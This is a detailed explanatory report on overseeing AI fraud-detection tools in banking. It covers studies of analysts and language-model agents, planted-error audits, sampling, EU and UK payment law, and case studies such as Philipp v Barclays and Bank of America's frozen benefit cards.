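Correcting one failure can make the other worse. If a manager warns analysts about automation bias, they may overrule the tool more often, and some of those extra decisions will let fraudulent payments through. If she warns them about missed frauds, they may refuse more genuine payments. To know whether her warning helped, she has to check which overrules were right.

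### What happened when fraud analysts saw the score

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts at an online merchant on purchases whose scores fell in the range where the merchant's model was unsure. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six facts that had moved the score most.

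With the score on screen, the analysts decided faster but less accurately. However, the researchers had made half of the purchases fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts saw at work. The analysts approved most purchases, as they would on a normal day, so they missed many of the frauds.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the band's real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The study also added explanations made of random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

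| Study | What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| | Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| | Data, score and explanation (three types) | 300 each | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data only | 500 | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
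| | Data and score | 500 | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |
| | Data, score and explanation (three types) | 500 each | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |
| | Data, score and meaningless explanation (two types) | 500 each | 81–83% | 30–39% | 10% | 56–62 s |

In the second experiment the score made the analysts more accurate, but only because they declined fewer genuine purchases. They caught no more frauds, and since a missed fraud costs the merchant more than a lost sale, the money lost to mistakes hardly changed.

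The analysts seem to have saved time mostly by escalating fewer purchases, rather than by reading faster. The share they escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation. If the average times include those ten minutes, as the paper implies, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, and meaningless explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts called themselves sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score and up to 36% with an explanation. A bank should not take analysts' confidence, or their liking for an explanation panel, as evidence that review works. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine, where biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did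 not remove the effect.

Three analysts at one merchant are too few to show how analysts in general behave. They also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. Still, their error rates show how much the earlier arithmetic depends on good reviewers. In the example with a £2,000 fraud, a £30 wrongful stop and a £6 review, analysts who catch 49% of frauds and wrongly stop 12% of genuine payments make review worth its cost only when the chance of fraud is between about 1% and 2%, instead of the earlier 0.4% to 9.8%. If a wrongful stop costs £500, the range is about 6% to 30%.

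### Comparing the combination with the tool alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks where people choose between set options, as a reviewer does.

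The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

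Most of those experiments predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

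Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer data people gained more from AI that explained itself. That might be because a language model's explanation can contain facts the reader did not have, but the comparison is exploratory and cannot show a cause. In the newer data, results were also better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work.

These results strengthen the earlier case for having an analyst ring the client or the payee's bank instead of re-reading the records that the tool has just scored. They also weaken the usual evidence for human review. When a supplier shows that analysts do better with its tool than without it, the tool alone might still do better than the two together. This becomes more likely as models improve. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared language models with 1,201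 people and found the models better at detecting fraud and at withstanding pressure from investors.

### Language models that investigate, draft and close cases

A language model can now gather the evidence, write up the case and propose a decision before the analyst opens the file. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) built a group of AI agents that investigate card-fraud alerts. One plans the next step, another writes code to search the transaction records, a third interprets the resulting charts and a fourth writes the report. If a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the agents can map her other purchases that week to see whether she was travelling.

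The agents investigated 1,500 borderline alerts in each of two well-known test datasets. This raised the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by almost 9%. But another language model gave the final verdict on each report, so the experiment does not show whether reading the reports would help a human analyst make better decisions.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has used in live work. A classifier scores customers as possible money mules, and a language model turns the ten facts that most influenced the score into a short case note. Three analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% of alerts from the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month.

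The result is probably due mostly to the classifier, which chose those alerts. The 89% may also be somewhat too high, because the analysts who confirmed the cases had first read a note on why each customer looked suspicious.

Before the launch, evaluators rated the notes on 20 cases. The chosen model scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test could not show how the model would describe an innocent one. The bank's template covers red flags, reasons and evidence but has no place for an innocent explanation, such as the warehouse worker's holiday booking.

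Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a better template for money-laundering alerts. The model must list supporting, contradicting and missing evidence separately and cite a record for each important claim. The system then changes a key fact, for example by removing a payment to a risky account, and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. On synthetic data, the model's notes scored 0.98 for valid citations but 0.88 for evidence support. A real record may not support the sentence that cites it, so reviewers still have to open the cited records.

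Closing alerts is riskier than drafting notes, because often nobody looks at a closed alert again. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 computer-security alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising a language-model agent, and every one dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The agents' records show three causes:

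- When a search returned nothing, the agents tended to treat that as a sign of innocence. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts in such cases.
- Asking an agent to check its own work did more harm than good. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- The agents searched no harder before closing an alert than before passing it to a person, although only closure ended the inquiry.

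The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides, with a stricter standard of proof for closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other designs. These results come from a single four-day attack scenario, and the researchers had studied the earlier failures on the same alerts, so the design may do less well elsewhere. A fraud team can still adopt the stricter standard. For example, "No earlier complaints about this payee" should not close a case unless somebody has checked that the search covered the right account and dates.

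A model that checks another model's notes can't be relied on to notice what they leave out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried made those checks usable. Human reviewers can't be relied on either. The same paper cites a study in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, which included omissions.

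### A procedure for reviewing one case

When an analyst opens the £9,000 transfer, she should first see the payment, the payee, the client's history and anything the client has told the app. The score, the recommendation and the AI-written note stay hidden until she has entered a provisional decision and a sentence explaining it. After seeing all three, she confirms or changes her decision.

Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide first. Whether they also become more accurate is less certain. In a 2026 medical trial described in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion. Hiding the score permanently would be a mistake, because the merchant's analysts declined more genuine purchases without it. Deciding once before seeing the score and again afterward takes time, so a bank might require it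 only for large refusals, long freezes and closures, and for a random sample of everything else. Comparing the two decisions would then show whether the tool changes the analysts' minds for better or worse.

An analyst knows that a case in her queue has probably scored at least 80, even if the screen doesn't show the score. The bank can weaken that clue by mixing in some unflagged payments, which it needs to sample anyway.

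The time allowed for a review should depend on what is at stake. A ten-minute call costs £5 at the wage used earlier. For a £9,000 transfer with an 8% chance of fraud, the expected loss is £720, so the call pays for itself if it exposes one in a hundred of the frauds that the analyst would otherwise release. Telling reviewers about these costs may not be enough, so managers should set the time for each type of case themselves. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of financial figures was given the costs of a check and of a missed error. It checked more when errors were more frequent, but it did not follow the rule that would have minimised the cost.

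The analyst needs the power to release a payment, extend the hold on it or refuse it without first persuading the team that runs the model. The legal standard of meaningful human involvement also requires real authority. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, staff who feel remote from an AI system are less likely to step in when something seems wrong. The bank can reduce analysts' fear of blame by judging them on a sample of their decisions, including wrongful refusals, and by accepting that a payment they reasonably released will sometimes turn out to be fraudulent.

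The reviewer should record the fact that decided the case and the best evidence against her decision, whether or not she agrees with the tool. If she has to give a written reason only when she overrules it, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear the queue. For a suspicious activity report, she should write down her grounds before a model drafts the text. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that draft such reports for investigators to refine, and an investigator can easily polish a draft without asking whether the suspicion behind it is sound.

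For an account closure, a long freeze or a refused refund, a second reviewer should decide from the file before reading the first reviewer's opinion. If the two disagree, someone more senior should hear from both reviewers.

Finally, the bank should send the analyst the outcomes of her cases as they arrive, marked as confirmed fraud, confirmed genuine or unknown. Unknown outcomes must not count as successes. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026) recommends recording outcomes in a structured form, so that the bank can also use them to correct its rules and retrain its model.

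### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers overrule 20. The agreement rate is 98% whether or not those overrules are right, so the bank can't judge quality from it. If all 20 are right, 10 errors remain. If only 8 are right, 22 of the tool's errors remain and the reviewers add 12, for a total of 34, which is more than the 30 the tool would have made alone. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrules are right.

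A low agreement rate doesn't show that reviewers are correcting wrong decisions either, because they may be overruling good recommendations. To find out, the bank has to know the right answer for at least some of the cases.

### Planting errors in the queue

Planting cases is the most direct way to know the right answer. The bank takes old cases with known outcomes, changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and puts them in the normal queue. Some should be frauds that the tool recommends releasing, and others genuine payments that it recommends refusing. In a few, the AI-written note should leave out a decisive fact that is still in the file. Staff should know that the bank plants cases, but not which ones. The software must intercept decisions on planted cases so that no real account is affected.

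Reviewers are unlikely to catch close to 100% of the errors a bank plants to test them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. A bank that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

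Using more planted cases also makes the measured catch rate more precise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A team can collect 100 cases over a few months. It should report the catch rate alongside the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overruled, because a reviewer who disputes every recommendation would catch every planted error.

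### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Planted cases test the reviewers, but they do not show what the tool misses. To find that out, the bank has to take a random sample of the payments it released automatically and investigate them as if they were alerts. Shuster and colleagues describe this as routine in card-fraud systems, which need the results to discover new kinds of fraud.

A bank can find no fraud in a random sample and still be missing many cases. If it checks 3,000 random payments and finds no fraud, the 95% upper limit on the fraud rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, which would be up to 1,000 frauds in a million payments. In the earlier example, 200 frauds were hidden among 994,205 unflagged payments. A random sample of 3,000 of those payments would have a better than even chance of containing no fraud.

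The limit also assumes that the investigators recognise every fraud they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The bank should therefore ring some of the clients and recheck the sample after a few months, when victims have had time to complain.

Reviewing 3,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 600 hours. To lower the limit to 0.02%, the bank would need 15,000 clean cases and 3,000 hours. It can learn more from the same number of hours by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are likely to be most common, and lightly elsewhere. It then has to weight the results, because payments near the threshold are not typical of the rest.

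*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the American food-aid programme, suggests that reviewing cases the AI doesn't flag can matter. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, they met the error target in 21 jurisdictions, even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, they met the target in 25 jurisdictions with an AI that caught only 60% of those errors.

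### Comparing the tool, the people and both together

To test whether human review is worthwhile, a bank can have several hundred closed cases with reliable outcomes each decided three ways: by the tool alone, by an analyst who sees no score, and by a different analyst who follows the full procedure. Random assignment keeps the easy cases from all going to one group. The mix of frauds and genuine payments should match the real queue, since an unrealistic mix may have distorted the first experiment with the merchant's analysts. The bank then totals the cost of missed frauds, wrongful stops and staff time for each method, using the same cost figures as for its thresholds.

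Analysts can't ring the client when they review old files, so the test will underrate them in authorised scams, where a conversation is their main advantage. The bank can make up for this with live cases in which analysts ring clients and decide, while the tool records what it would have done without showing them. The bank also has to follow up refused payments with the client or the payee's bank.

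The bank should break the results down by client group, such as by age, disability, nationality and whether the client regularly sends money abroad. For each group, it should compare the share of genuine payments stopped before and after review, and do the same for the share of frauds released. Zhang and colleagues report that their mule model gave older customers higher risk scores, and they say age and geography need regular checks. Reviewers may correct such a pattern or make it worse. Small groups need larger samples, because if the bank wrongly stops 1 of 20 genuine payments in a sample, the group's true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 25%.

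### When to widen or withdraw the tool's authority

Before the test, the bank should decide which results would change the arrangement, and by how much. Otherwise a manager under pressure to cut costs can pick out a figure that supports more automation.

| Result | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The tool alone costs clients and the bank less than the tool with reviewers, and no client group does clearly worse | Let the tool take this step alone for this type of payment, and keep sampling |
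| Reviewers lower the total cost | Keep human approval |
| Reviewers catch few planted errors | Stop counting review as a safeguard, and limit the tool to short, reversible steps until they catch more |
| Samples of unflagged payments contain more fraud than the agreed limit | Lower the threshold, or end automatic release for the type of payment affected |
| The tool wrongly stops one client group far more often than others | End automatic stops based on the signals responsible, and have people decide those cases if they do better |
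| The supplier changes the model, or a new scam appears | Suspend any recent extension of the tool's authority until the bank has repeated the test |

A good test result justifies using the tool only for the step that the bank tested. If the tool does well at refusing £200 card purchases, that doesn't show it will do well with £9,000 transfers, let alone account closures. Some decisions should stay with people even if the tool performs better, because the law requires it or the client has a right to be heard before suffering serious harm.

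A bank should also be slower to extend the tool's authority than to withdraw it. Victims may take months to complain, so after four good weeks the bank has not yet seen most of the tool's mistakes. It can first extend the tool's authority to a random tenth of eligible payments and compare them with the rest after three months. But if the tool starts freezing genuine clients' accounts, the manager on duty should be able to switch off automatic freezes the same evening.

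## Stopping a payment or freezing an account

Switching off automatic freezes is an emergency measure. In normal operation, a bank needs a set order of steps, from a warning to closing the account, and a point in each step where a person takes over from the tool. It should go straight to the mildest step that can stop the loss, because a thief will click past a warning and a deceived client will pass an identity check.

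The hours in this table are suggestions. The law sets some outer limits.

| Step | What the tool may do at once | When a person takes over | What the firm tells the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Show it before she confirms the payment | If she asks for help, or continues with a large payment after a specific warning | Which scam the payment resembles, and how she can check |
| Question | Ask what the payment is for and who gave her the account number | If her answer conflicts with the records or matches a known script | Why the bank is asking |
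| Extra identity check | Demand another proof of identity | If she fails the check or can't do it | Which proofs it accepts, including one that needs no smartphone |
| Short hold | Stop one payment for up to two hours | Before the hold ends; only a person may extend it | That the money hasn't left, why, what the bank needs from her, and when it will decide |
| Refusal | Refuse card purchases and instant transfers | Before the refusal of an ordinary transfer; within two hours of refusing an instant one | The reason, and how to have the refusal corrected |
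| Freeze | Block outgoing payments during a suspected theft | Within two hours, then daily | What the freeze blocks, what still works, and whom to ring |
| Closure | Nothing | From the start | The date, whatever reasons the law allows, and how to appeal |

### Warnings, questions and identity checks

A useful warning describes the scam that the payment resembles. For the £9,000 transfer, the app could tell the client that no bank or police force ever asks people to move savings to a safe account. A victim of that scam can recognise her situation, and a client who is paying her builder can see that the warning doesn't apply. A general reminder to beware of fraud doesn't help clients tell these situations apart, and people stop reading it if it appears on every transfer.

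The tool can also ask the client questions, as long as a person reads any answers that don't match the payment. If the client selects "building work" as the purpose but the receiving account belongs to a cryptocurrency exchange, an analyst should ring her, because another warning is a weak response.

Identity checks work best before any money moves, and the EU is about to slow some of them deliberately under its new Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the final compromise text of 17 April. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal five days later, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Formal adoption is a separate step, and some provisions will apply only 27 months after the regulation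 enters into force, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

Under the agreed text, a client who raises her spending limit remotely must wait four hours for the new limit to take effect. The same delay applies when someone remotely activates the bank's app for an existing client. The client can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change also takes four hours, so a thief who has just taken over the account can't switch the delay off immediately. The bank must also notify the client of a new activation through different channels. If she replies that it wasn't her, the bank must cut off the app's access without undue delay.

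This control applies to everyone and needs no score or analyst. Only a client who receives a message about a phone she doesn't own has to act. The control is much less effective against a patient fraudster, who can keep a client deceived for an afternoon.

### How well warnings and calls work

In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on people who had already fallen victim to telemarketing fraud. They warned some participants about a particular scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience rang them and pitched a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings reduced the number who clearly accepted the offer. The matching warning produced more outright refusals but, unlike the other, had lost some of its effect by the fourth week.

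That result supports giving people specific warnings and repeating them from time to time. It is weaker evidence that a message would work halfway through a real scam, when the fraudster has been talking to the victim for an hour and has told her what the bank will say.

The best-known figure for bank staff comes from BankSafe, a training programme that AARP, an organisation for older people, runs for American branch employees. Virginia Tech researchers found that trained employees saved about 16 times as much money as untrained ones. Part of the difference may come from reporting, because trained employees also know better what to record. Neither study measured what happens when an analyst rings a client who has the fraudster waiting on another line.

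A bank can test this itself by randomly assigning held payments to its current warning, a new warning or a call, and following each group for several months. It would then compare how much money clients lose and how many genuine payments they give up. The share of clients who cancel is a poor measure on its own. If 20 out of 100 clients cancel after a warning and only eight of the 100 payments were frauds, at least 12 of the cancelled payments were genuine.

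The test needs about 2,550 held payments in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall in completed frauds from 8% to 6% of those payments. A bank that holds 100 such payments a day could fill three groups in about 11 weeks. A small firm would have to pool its results with other firms.

### Ten seconds for an instant transfer

The two-hour hold recommended earlier for the £9,000 transfer doesn't work for an instant transfer in euros. EU law requires the money to be available in the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. The agreed text therefore excuses the bank from contacting the payer about a suspicious instant transfer. The bank has to decide from its monitoring and whatever else it knows, and if it refuses the transfer, it must notify the payer within the same ten seconds.

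So the tool has to refuse the order without anyone's approval. This is an exception to the earlier advice that a person should approve refusals, and it is tolerable only because the client still has her money. In law a refused order counts as never received, so she can place it again. But if nothing has changed, the new order will probably get the same score and be refused again. An analyst needs the power to clear this payee for this client, and should ring her within a couple of hours, before she gives up.

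The bank could also invite her to send the money as an ordinary transfer. It then has until the end of the next business day to get the money to the recipient's bank, which is ample time for a telephone call. For these transfers, the agreed text requires the bank to:

- suspend the payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud
- tell the client what information or action it needs from her, with enough detail for her to understand the risk
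- make all reasonable efforts to contact her, and give her a way to reach the bank at any time
- decide whether to execute the payment, even if she hasn't replied by the deadline

The last duty affects the earlier suggestion that a hold should lapse and the payment go out if nobody has called the client in time. In the EU, the bank would have to assess the payment on the evidence it has. If it released the money while there were still good reasons to suspect fraud, it would normally have to bear the loss, even if it did so because of a long queue.

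The article on refusals doesn't require a person to approve or review one. The preamble comes nearest, permitting a refusal or suspension based solely on automated processing only with suitable measures to protect the client's rights and interests. This wording closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, where such measures usually include access to a person. A preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty, but a bank that offered no human review would be taking a risk. The article itself requires the bank to give specific reasons for a refusal and, where applicable, to explain how the client can have it corrected. The bank can't charge the client for refusing a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

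### Unusual payments and suspicious ones

Under the agreed text, an unusual payment order is not by itself an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. This matters for automated tools because many of them detect departures from a client's habits. The £9,000 transfer is unusual because it is the largest the client has made this year and goes to someone she has never paid. If she also added the payee during a phone call, and another bank has reported the receiving account, her bank is closer to having an objectively justified reason.

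Under the preamble, an unusual payment is an early indication that may call for a closer look. A bank can therefore let its tool warn or question the client when a payment is out of character. Before the tool suspends the payment, it should have found at least one fact that points to fraud rather than to a legitimate purchase, such as a new kitchen. A mismatch between the typed name and the name on the account can support a suspension but can't justify it alone.

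This test can conflict with the cost arithmetic. With a £30 cost for a wrongful stop and no reviewer, stopping a £9,000 transfer was worthwhile at any chance of fraud above 0.33%. At that level, about 299 out of 300 such payments are genuine, and a bank would struggle to argue that it had objectively justified reasons to suspect any one of them. The agreed text sets no percentage, but it forbids a bank to refuse a payment that meets the conditions of the client's contract unless the law provides a ground. A bank may therefore have to set its threshold for holds higher than the cost rule implies, and rely on warnings and questions for payments below it.

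The bank also needs a record of the facts behind each decision, because it bears the burden of proof. A court can't tell from a model score of 84 whether the score reflects signs of fraud or only a change in the customer's habits.

### Two levels of suspicion at the recipient's bank

The recipient's bank often has better evidence than the payer's. It can see that the account is three weeks old and that money leaves it minutes after arriving. The agreed text sets two levels of suspicion for this bank:

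- If it has objectively justified reasons to suspect that an incoming payment is fraudulent, it may keep the money out of the recipient's account and send it back.
- If the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible", it must do so.

The preamble describes the higher level as strong, consistent and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. Lawmakers set it high so that banks wouldn't respond to the new duty by turning away whole groups of customers.

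The warehouse worker's five payments of £400 might justify suspicion, in which case his bank may return the money. It has no duty to do so, because a shared holiday would explain the payments equally well and the evidence is therefore not incontrovertible. The bank would have to return the money if all five payers' banks reported that their customers had paid for a flat that didn't exist.

A tool can find signs of fraud much more easily than it can rule out innocent explanations, but only ruling out those explanations separates the two levels. The recipient's bank has the same ten seconds on an instant transfer, so an analyst can't do this case by case. The bank's staff have to decide in advance which combinations of facts leave no innocent explanation, and keep that list short. In all other cases, the tool may return the payment, and a person should then review the recipient's account before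 the bank takes any further action against him. The payers can resend any money he loses this way, provided that the bank tells him what happened as far as confidentiality rules allow.

### The client's own instruction: Philipp v Barclays

British law, by contrast, started from the bank's duty to follow its client's instructions. A fraudster deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband by posing as an employee of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority who was working with the National Crime Agency. She transferred £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and attempts to recover it failed, according to the case summary for the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023).

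In *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), the law firm Wedlake Bell recounts that a police officer visited Mrs Philipp and her husband at home and told them that it was a fraud. She still went to a Barclays branch and gave the payment instruction. One case can't show how often warnings fail, but a message in an app would have had little chance of stopping her when a specific warning from a police officer in person had not.

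She sued Barclays, arguing that it should have held back the payments for as long as it had reasonable grounds to believe they were part of a fraud against her. She relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case. A bank owes that duty when somebody acting for the customer, such as a company director, gives an instruction and the bank has reason to think that person is stealing from the customer. Barclays won in the first court, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision.

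On 12 July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Barclays. Lord Leggatt, who gave the only judgment, called the duty to carry out a customer's payment instructions "strict" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court*, 2023). The Quincecare duty applies when an agent may have no real authority to give the instruction. Mrs Philipp gave hers in person, and although a lie had led her to do so, nobody doubted that she wanted Barclays to make the payments. According to the law firm Travers Smith, however, the court let her pursue a second claim, that the bank had been too slow in trying to recall the money once the fraud came to light.

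In 2023, the legally safest course for a bank was to make any payment the client had clearly authorised. It needed a legal or contractual ground to stop the payment, and it generally owed the client nothing under this duty if the money went to a fraudster.

Two changes in October 2024 did not overturn the judgment but changed banks' position in practice. On 7 October a rule took effect that requires payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised scams, so a bank that sends such a payment now often loses money. On 30 October banks gained the power to delay suspicious payments, which FCA guidance presents as supporting the reimbursement rule. Neither change would have guaranteed Mrs Philipp her money back. The reimbursement rule covers only payments within the UK, and hers went abroad.

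The agreed EU text would require banks to suspend suspicious payments, whereas British banks may choose whether to delay them. A client whose bank ignored good evidence of fraud would then have the claim that the Supreme Court denied Mrs Philipp.

### Up to four business days in Britain

British banks normally have until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the recipient's bank, although most transfers take seconds. Before October 2024, they could therefore hold a payment for two hours without missing the deadline. The new power lets them hold it until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order.

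The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The draft of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* requires it to establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. If the client orders a transfer on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds and can hold the money until the end of Wednesday, six calendar days after the order. A public holiday would add another day.

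The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the client or relevant third parties. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* lists the police and other banks as examples of these third parties. The bank must tell the client about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything she needs to do.

A tool can start such a delay, but it's hard to see how a tool alone could justify a long one. If nobody has tried to ring the client, the recipient's bank or the police by Monday, the delay isn't serving its legal purpose. A shortage of analysts to ring them doesn't make the delay necessary. As soon as the analyst has her answers, the bank should decide, even if three days remain. The full four days make sense for a case like Mrs Philipp's, in which a relative, a police officer or a second conversation may succeed where the first call failed.

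### Freezing an account

Freezing an account requires a stronger reason than holding a payment, and a faster review. The usual reason is that a thief has control of the account. If the client has been deceived into paying a fraudster, a freeze would stop her from paying anyone. Holding her payments to the fraudster would usually be enough.

The agreed EU text sets conditions for blocking a "payment instrument", such as a card or the procedure for ordering transfers. The bank must give the client specific reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless the law forbids it. Within two business days it must assess whether the block is still justified, and it must lift the block once the reasons no longer apply. The client can ask the bank to lift the block at any time, free of charge. At least during business hours, she must also be able to get free help from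 a person, in an official language of the country where the bank provides the service.

These minimum standards leave gaps. If the tool blocks a card on Friday evening, two business days can last until Tuesday evening, and the client may not reach a person before Monday. The clause also does not require a person to make the assessment. A bank might claim to have complied by having its software rescore the account on Tuesday, although rescoring the same records would add no new information.

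### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid cards. Some criminals stole from cardholders, and others claimed benefits in false names. When cardholders reported withdrawals they hadn't made, US law required the bank to investigate.

From the autumn of 2020, the bank used an automated filter instead of those investigations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the OCC described the practice in orders issued in July 2022. The filter checked reports for a simple set of warning signs meant to identify people who falsely reported a theft to get a refund. If a report matched, the bank rejected the claim and froze the account. It also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid.

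A woman could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits by reporting that $200 had been stolen. Many of these people had no other income, and the CFPB found that the bank gave them little recourse when there had been no fraud. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate the cardholders, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars more.

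The bank should have had an investigator review the case after the filter's match and before rejecting the claim. The investigator could have checked where the cardholder usually shopped, where the disputed withdrawal took place, and whether she could have been in both places. The decision wasn't urgent because the disputed money had already gone, so the bank could have taken a few days to investigate before accusing her of lying.

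The freeze was even harder to justify. If a thief has copied a card, the bank can cancel it and send a new one, which protects the balance and lets the owner keep using the money. The bank had a better reason to hold the money when it suspected that the whole benefit claim was false, but that suspicion needed its own evidence.

A quick appeal would have limited the harm. If a cardholder could have reached someone the same day to check her identity and lift the freeze, she would have lost an afternoon instead of going weeks without money for rent and food. The appeal would not have corrected the first error, and her claim for the stolen $200 would still have needed an investigation. Some people would never have appealed, because they didn't know they could or had run out of phone credit. Same-day appeals also need staff, and the bank had adopted the filter when it faced a surge of claims.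 With too few investigators, it would have done better to let the tool replace cards automatically and reserve its investigators for rejections.

### Closing an account

The agreed EU text will require banks to share data about suspected fraud, but a bank will not be allowed to end a customer's contract or reject a new customer solely because of data another bank has shared, without assessing that data.

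Without that rule, one bank's false positive could stop the warehouse worker from opening an account anywhere. This could happen if his bank reported his account as a suspected mule account and every other bank's tool gave the report heavy weight. No single bank would think it had made the decision. The preamble calls for a detailed investigation before a bank withdraws its services on such grounds. An analyst should ask the reporting bank what it found and whether anyone has since cleared him.

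### An appeal that works

An appeal is only useful if the client can reach someone with the power to change the outcome. The bank should include a phone number for appeals in the message that announces the hold or freeze, and also list it on its website, because a careful client won't trust a number in a text message. Clients should also be able to appeal in a branch, since a thief may control their phone.

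| What the client objects to | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hold | An analyst who can release the payment | Before the two hours end | The payment goes out, unless specific grounds for suspicion remain |
| A refused instant transfer | An analyst who can clear the payee | Two hours | The duty manager takes the case |
| A freeze | A senior analyst who didn't impose it | Four hours, or 10 a.m. for a freeze that begins overnight | The freeze shrinks to the disputed payments |
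| A closure | A manager outside the fraud team | Ten business days, before the closure takes effect | The account stays open |

What the analyst who answers the call must check depends on the suspected fraud. If the bank suspects a thief, the analyst needs to establish who is calling. A passcode sent to the client's phone proves little if the thief has the phone, so the analyst should use something the thief is unlikely to control, such as a visit to a branch or a number the client registered years ago. If the bank suspects a scam, the caller is probably the real client, and the analyst has to test her story. Fraudsters tell victims to call and complain, so an angry client whose identity is confirmed may still be about to lose her savings.

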